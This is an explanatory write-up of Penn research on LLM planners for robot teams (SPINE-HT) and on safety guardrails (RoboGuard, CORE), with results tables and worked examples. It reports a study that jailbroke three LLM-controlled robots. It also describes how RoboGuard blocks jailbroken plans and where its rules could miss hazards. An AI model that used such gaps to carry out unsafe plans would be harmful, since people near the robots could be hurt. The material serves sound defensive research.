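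The LLM can require a certain type of robot, or a particular one, for a subtask. An optimiser then divides the subtasks that are ready among the $R$ robots. If $T$ subtasks are ready, $X_{rt}=1$ means that robot $r$ gets subtask $t$, and the optimiser solves

$$\min_X \sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_{rt}X_{rt}\quad\text{with}\quad \sum_{t}X_{rt}=1\ \text{for every } r,\qquad \sum_{r}X_{rt}\le 1\ \text{for every } t.$$

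Each robot gets one subtask, and no two robots get the same one. A robot with no suitable subtask gets an "idle" task. The cost $C_{rt}$ is the distance the robot would have to travel, or infinity if it can't do the subtask. In practice, the researchers use 1,000 in place of infinity.

Suppose that a Husky without a camera and a Spot with one have two subtasks to share, with these costs:

| | Inspect the barrel | Explore rough ground |
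|---|---|---|
| Husky | 1,000 | 60 |
| Spot | 50 | 20 |

Spot is closer to the rough ground, but sending it there would leave the barrel to the Husky, for a total of 20 + 1,000 = 1,020. The other assignment totals 50 + 60 = 110, so Spot inspects the barrel and the Husky explores. If the distances are in metres, the formula treats a possible subtask more than a kilometre away as worse than an impossible one. It also ignores speed, so any preference for sending a faster robot on a longer trip has to come from the LLM.

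After the robots report back, the LLM revises the graph. In a real mission with four robots, the user reported a chemical barrel near some people and asked the team to set up communications and map the area. SPINE-HT first sent the Jackal to act as a radio relay, the Husky to rough terrain and the drone to map more distant ground. The Jackal found a person, and the drone added new roads to the map. SPINE-HT then sent Spot to explore one of the new areas and check whether the person was hurt. Spot found the barrel on the way, so the planner moved the barrel inspection earlier in the plan.

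For comparison, the researchers ran COHERENT, an earlier LLM planner for mixed robot teams, on the same 24 simulated missions. They judged the number of subtasks and the choice of robots against an expert's step-by-step plan.

| Missions | Planner | Success | Subtasks, relative to expert | Subtasks given to the right robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, inferring subtasks | SPINE-HT | 100% | 1.0 | 90% |
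| | COHERENT | 37.5% | 6.2 | 81% |
| Simulated, using robots' abilities | SPINE-HT | 75% | 1.3 | 84% |
| | COHERENT | 37.5% | 5.5 | 87% |
| Simulated, exploration | SPINE-HT | 100% | 1.2 | 86% |
| | COHERENT | 50% | 2.5 | 66% |
| Real robots | SPINE-HT | 87.5% | 1.15 | 81% |

If each simulated category had eight missions, as the percentages suggest, SPINE-HT completed 22 of 24 and COHERENT 10. COHERENT chose robots slightly better in the category about robots' abilities, so SPINE-HT's advantage doesn't seem to come mainly from robot choice. COHERENT tended to move one robot at a time from node to node, which made its plans long and prone to hallucination. It also often failed to detect that a mission was complete.

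In ablations on six missions, SPINE-HT still completed all six when the LLM, rather than the optimiser, assigned the robots. But it did so less efficiently, and the share of subtasks that went to the right robot fell from 90.2% to 80.0%. Without feedback from the robots, it completed none of the missions.

The 87.5% success rate on real robots represents 14 of 16 missions, with teams of two to four robots. These missions did not include COHERENT, and seven of the 16 were variations on a chemical barrel or spill. In one failed run, the validator caught an invented destination, but the LLM couldn't find a workable replacement. In another, the LLM misread a report that a subtask had failed and declared the mission a success. This error resembles SPINE's early stop at the first radio tower.

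### Use by other groups

No group outside Penn seems to have published results from running SPINE, PRISM or SPINE-HT, or from repeating their tests, although a minor use within another paper would be easy to miss. Ravichandran and colleagues have released the code for SPINE and the code, models and training data for PRISM. In June 2025, about nine months after they created the SPINE repository, an index of open-source projects listed it with 12 stars and no forks, which are copies that other programmers make to build on.

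Other researchers cite the work. *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025) cites SPINE and the air-ground paper, and *ADM-Planner* (2026), which deals with memory in long missions, also cites the air-ground paper. *Ro-SLM* (2026) applies an approach similar to PRISM's to drones. Like PRISM, it uses a large model to invent the training tasks, but its small model writes code, and the large model scores the results during training. Its success makes PRISM's general idea more credible, though it doesn't test PRISM itself.

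Independent comparison would be difficult. In their field paper, Ravichandran and colleagues say they know of no standard test for language-specified missions across large outdoor areas. Other groups would need similar robots, a large site and missions of their own design. In *Grounded Generative Intelligence for Safe and Efficient Physical AI*, a 2025 Penn Engineering project plan, Pappas, Kumar and their colleague Hamed Hassani promise datasets and benchmarks for small onboard planners, partly to encourage wider adoption.

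## From checking that a plan is feasible to checking that it is safe

SPINE's validator checks whether the robot can reach a place, but not whether going there might hurt someone. It treats a crowded corridor and an empty one the same way if the map has the same links for both. This matters more for a planner that fills in the missing parts of an instruction, because the user may not know where the robot will go. In GRASP Lab's 2026 article on robot safety, Ravichandran says that robots working around people need safeguards that account for "the possibility that even reasonable instructions can lead to harm."

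Other instructions are malicious from the start. In November 2024, Choi's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reported that Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues had jailbroken all three LLM-controlled robotic systems they tested. One of these systems used a Jackal, the type of robot that ran SPINE.

### How the planning and safety work are connected

The SPINE paper and the jailbreak study both appeared in October 2024, so Ravichandran's work on planning and his work on safety began together. The dates don't support the idea that he took up safety after seeing what could go wrong with SPINE.

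Ravichandran doesn't seem to have explained in public how he came to work on safety. In Choi's article he gives the group's mission planner as an example of a good use of LLMs in robotics, for infrastructure inspection and disaster response, because the researchers did not want their results to put people off using LLMs in the field. Pappas says in the same article that different communities had traditionally studied jailbreaking and robot control, and that the study brought the two together.

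Some of the safety expertise came from his coauthors. Robey had already co-written a 2020 paper on control barrier functions, the method that CORE later used to keep a robot inside a safe area. When GRASP Lab announced the results of the jailbreak study in *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, Kumar said the group was developing a framework to ensure that robots take only actions that conform to social norms.

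The papers do show a technical connection. RoboGuard uses the same kind of semantic map as SPINE, and the team tested it on SPINE. In the CORE paper, Ravichandran and colleagues suggest distilling CORE's model to make it faster, citing PRISM, and linking CORE to language-driven planners, citing SPINE. This suggests that the planning work gave the group a planner to protect and a map to write safety rules about. It may also have motivated Ravichandran to work on safety, but that is a guess.

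PRISM adds a practical reason to connect feasibility checks with safety checks, because its small models probably inherit the large model's safety weaknesses. Its filter would not prevent this, since a harmful run in the training data can still finish successfully. Ravichandran and colleagues recommend adding a separate safeguard such as RoboGuard in the short term. Later work could build safety goals into the training.

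### RoboGuard

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoboGuard, a two-stage guardrail, separate from the planner, that checks the planner's output and blocks or replaces unsafe plans before the robot acts.

In the first stage, a second LLM turns general safety rules into specific ones. It receives the general rules, a description of what the robot can do and the current map. It never receives the user's messages, so a jailbreak aimed at the planner doesn't reach it directly. It writes out its reasoning, then gives the specific rules in linear temporal logic, in which $G$ means "always".

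The second stage uses no language model. Standard software translates the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a plan one action at a time and tracks whether the plan has broken a rule. If it has, RoboGuard computes a replacement that obeys the rules and keeps as much of the original plan as possible.

Suppose the map has two regions, region_1 and region_2, with a direct link from the robot's position to each. A note on the map records a chemical spill in region_1. The user asks the robot to visit both, and the planner proposes

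$$\text{goto(region\_1)},\quad \text{goto(region\_2)}.$$

SPINE's validator would accept this plan because the robot can reach both regions. RoboGuard's second LLM has a general rule against entering dangerous areas. It finds the spill on the map and writes

$$G\,\neg\,\text{goto(region\_1)},$$

which means "at every step, do not go to region_1". The automaton for this rule has two states, "no violation" and "violation". It starts in the first and moves to the second when it reads goto(region_1), and nothing later in the plan can move it back. RoboGuard therefore rejects the plan and replaces it with goto(region_2) alone.

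When SPINE's validator rejects a plan, it returns an error message and lets the planner try again. That works if the plan included a road that doesn't exist, but a jailbroken planner's second attempt may be as harmful as its first, so it makes sense for RoboGuard to compute the replacement plan itself.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove a theorem about this second stage. If $\varphi_{\text{safe}}$ stands for all the rules from the first stage and $\tau$ for the plan that reaches the robot, then

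$$\tau \models \varphi_{\text{safe}},$$

which means that the plan satisfies every rule. However harmful the planner's proposal, the robot receives only a plan that complies.

The theorem does not guarantee that the rules are right. If the second LLM overlooks the spill, the original plan passes the check. A rule can also be too narrow. In SPINE, `map_region` drives the robot to a region just as `goto` does, so `map_region` needs a rule like the one above. And if the only road to region_2 ran through region_1, a rule about destinations alone would let the robot drive through the spill.

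### RoboGuard's tests

Ravichandran and colleagues tested RoboGuard using SPINE's planner and mapping software. Under jailbreak attacks, the robot carried out 92.3% of unsafe plans without RoboGuard and 2.3% with it. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker knew the most about RoboGuard. RoboGuard did not reduce performance on safe tasks. This matters because a guardrail could stop every unsafe plan by blocking all plans.

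These figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the protection comes from keeping the user's messages away from the second LLM and how much comes from the formal check. The team did test the effect of the second LLM's written reasoning, but only in an office building. There, 4.3% of unsafe plans got through with the reasoning and a higher percentage without it. The theorem holds for both versions, so the extra failures must come from worse rules, which suggests that writing the rules is harder than enforcing them.

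RoboGuard also needs an accurate map, as Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge. The second LLM can't write a rule about a person who is missing from the map. This could happen with SPINE even without an attacker, because its object detector searches only for the types of object that the planner lists. A planner looking for a supply depot might not list people.

### CORE: rules from camera images

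RoboGuard needs a map before its second LLM can write rules, and a map made of regions and objects leaves out much of what makes a situation dangerous. Other safeguards need a user who knows the site to state the rules in advance, such as "stay away from the kitchen". CORE uses a VLM to infer the rules from the robot's camera images while the robot is moving, so it needs neither an existing map nor rules from a user.

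The VLM still gets general guidance. Its prompt describes five kinds of thing to look for: physical obstacles, signs of danger, people and other things to keep a respectful distance from, arrangements that mean "do not enter", and surfaces meant for travel. The prompt doesn't name the specific objects at a site. The VLM has to decide which objects belong to which kind, then describe safe and unsafe areas with four operators:

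| Operator | Area it marks in the image | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `ON` | a surface | the floor, as safe |
| `NEAR` | an object itself | a table, as unsafe |
| `AROUND` | an object and a margin around it | a wet floor sign, as unsafe |
| `BETWEEN` | the space between several objects | the gaps in a line of cones, as unsafe |

A segmentation model, which outlines objects in an image, then finds the pixels for each description. CORE combines all the safe areas and removes all the unsafe ones:

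$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{safe}}=\Big(\bigcup_j \mathcal{I}^{\text{safe}}_j\Big)\setminus\Big(\bigcup_k \mathcal{I}^{\text{unsafe}}_k\Big).$$

If `ON(floor)` is safe and `AROUND(wet_floor_sign)` is unsafe, the safe area is the floor minus a patch around the sign. The `AROUND` margin has a fixed width in pixels, so it covers more than twice as much ground at seven metres as at three.

A depth camera gives each pixel's position in the room. CORE places these points on a grid with cells 20 centimetres wide and counts the safe and unsafe points in each. It labels a cell safe if at least half of its points are safe. A cell first labelled safe therefore keeps that label until its unsafe points outnumber its safe ones, so an early mistake can take time to correct.

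### Keeping the robot inside the safe area

CORE enforces the rules with a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the robot's position that is positive inside the safe area, zero at its edge and negative outside. In CORE, $h$ is the distance to the nearest edge, with a minus sign if the robot is outside. The robot may approach the edge, but only at a speed that falls as it gets closer:

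$$\frac{dh}{dt}\ge -0.25\,h.$$

The robot can approach the edge at up to 0.25 metres per second when it is one metre away, and at up to 0.05 metres per second when it is 20 centimetres away. At the edge the limit is zero, so the robot can't cross. The top speed in the team's safety calculation is 0.35 metres per second, and a robot approaching at that speed reaches the limit 1.4 metres from the edge. The formula doesn't restrict movement along the edge or away from it.

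The robot's ordinary controller proposes a command $u_{\text{nom}}$. CORE sends the robot the command $u$ that minimises $\lVert u-u_{\text{nom}}\rVert^2$ among those that satisfy the limit. If the proposed command already satisfies the limit, CORE leaves it unchanged. Stopping is always allowed, so CORE can always find a valid command.

Unlike RoboGuard, which works on the plan, CORE works on the robot's motion, so it can be used with any planner. But its rules cover only where the robot may be, whereas RoboGuard's temporal logic can also restrict other actions and their order.

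All of this assumes that CORE recognises an unsafe area before the robot enters it. If an update to the grid marked the robot's current position as unsafe, the robot would already have broken the rule.

### CORE's tests

Ravichandran and colleagues ran CORE five times on each of twelve tasks in a simulated warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. For half of the tasks, they chose goals that would lead the robot somewhere inappropriate, such as past a line of cones, close to a forklift or across the grass next to a sidewalk. They made the other half safe to test whether CORE would interfere unnecessarily.

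| Method | All tasks | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe behaviour prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE with the correct rules supplied | 98.3% | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 95.0% | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Rules written before deployment, without images | 55.0% | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Obstacle avoidance only | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |

The overall gap between 95.0% and 55.0% understates the benefit of the images, because a robot that only avoids obstacles gets 50% by completing the safe tasks and failing all the unsafe ones. On the unsafe tasks, CORE succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, compared with 5 of 30 for the version that wrote its rules in advance. That version had to rely on generic rules, such as avoiding "hazard indicators", which worked only for obvious hazards such as prominent warning signs.

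On a real Spot robot in a lab, CORE succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, with the same success rate on safe and unsafe tasks. In one failed run, the VLM was too cautious and blocked a safe route. In the other three, the system misidentified objects or put the unsafe area in the wrong place, which better reasoning about context would not have fixed.

As with RoboGuard, written reasoning helped. On 100 images from the team's experiments, the VLM correctly classified 91% of safe areas and 85% of unsafe ones. Without written reasoning, these figures fell to 61% and 77%, though the time per image also fell, from 4.1 seconds to 2.8.

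In the full system, the VLM took 4.37 seconds on average. A robot moving at 0.35 metres per second covers about 1.5 metres in that time, which may be acceptable for a sign or a line of cones, but a person walking at normal speed covers about six metres. CORE also discards measurements from within three metres of the robot, because nearby objects block the camera's view and cause VLM errors. Ordinary obstacle avoidance would therefore have to handle a person who steps out of a doorway two metres ahead.

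A smaller version of the VLM halved the delay but got only 67% of unsafe areas right. The larger one needs 20.4 gigabytes of memory, while PRISM's small planners need less than 5. A robot out of radio range could therefore struggle to run CORE as tested, even if PRISM's planner fitted on board. Penn Engineering's 2025 project plan proposes developing small onboard planners and contextual safety checks together.

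### The 90% guarantee

Ravichandran and colleagues also calculate that CORE will keep the robot safe on at least 90% of its trajectories. The idea is that a robot heading straight for an unnoticed danger gets several chances to notice it. From four metres away, at 0.35 metres per second, it has about 11.4 seconds. If the VLM needs three seconds per image, it can check three images in that time. If each check has a 75% chance of detecting the danger, independently of the others, the chance of missing it every time is

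$$0.25^3\approx 1.6\%.$$

The full proof is more demanding, because it also penalises detections that come when the robot is already close.

The three-second delay is optimistic. With the measured 4.37 seconds, only two checks fit, and the chance of missing both is about 6.3%. This is still below 10%, so the longer delay alone may not invalidate the guarantee.

The independence assumption matters much more. The 75% figure is a cautious estimate based on the 85% result for unsafe areas, and the calculation assumes that this figure applies in every context. But the VLM might fail consistently in some situations, for example with a type of warning sign it doesn't recognise, and then checking again wouldn't help. If it always failed in a quarter of situations and always succeeded in the rest, the guarantee would drop to 75%. Ravichandran and colleagues give this figure and call their assumption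 "not conservative". The paper's main text describes setting aside a third of the allowed risk for such situations, but the calculation in the appendix sets aside none.

The 75% estimate also covers only the VLM's part of the work. On the real robot, most failures came from identifying and locating objects after the VLM had produced its rules.

The team cites the 93% success rate on unsafe tasks in simulation as support for the guarantee. The result is consistent with the guarantee, but a system with a true success rate of 85% would do at least as well in 30 runs about 15% of the time.

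### Should safety depend on a model's judgement?

RoboGuard and CORE enforce rules with conventional, provable methods, but a model writes the rules. In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) argues for safety layers that "don't depend on the AI being right", such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake. Barez co-wrote *Beyond alignment* with Robey, Ravichandran and others, so this is a difference of emphasis among co-authors.

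Fixed protections don't require anyone to trust a model's interpretation of the scene, although the robot must still detect a person to enforce a zone around them. They cover only dangers that someone anticipated. In CORE's tests, simple obstacle avoidance prevented none of the unsafe behaviour, because the robot could cross a line of cones or enter an area marked by a wet floor sign without hitting anything.

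The two approaches can work together. According to GRASP Lab, *Beyond alignment* calls for explicit rules in the model's instructions, safety checks at several stages of the system, and training data that includes safety information. RoboGuard and CORE are checks at two different stages, and fixed zones and an emergency brake could be added as others. But they would not catch everything. In one of CORE's hospital runs, the VLM listed the trash can and the table as obstacles but missed a wet floor sign visible in the image. A protective zone around people would not have kept the robot off the wet floor, and an emergency brake would have helped only if someone or something else had noticed the sign.
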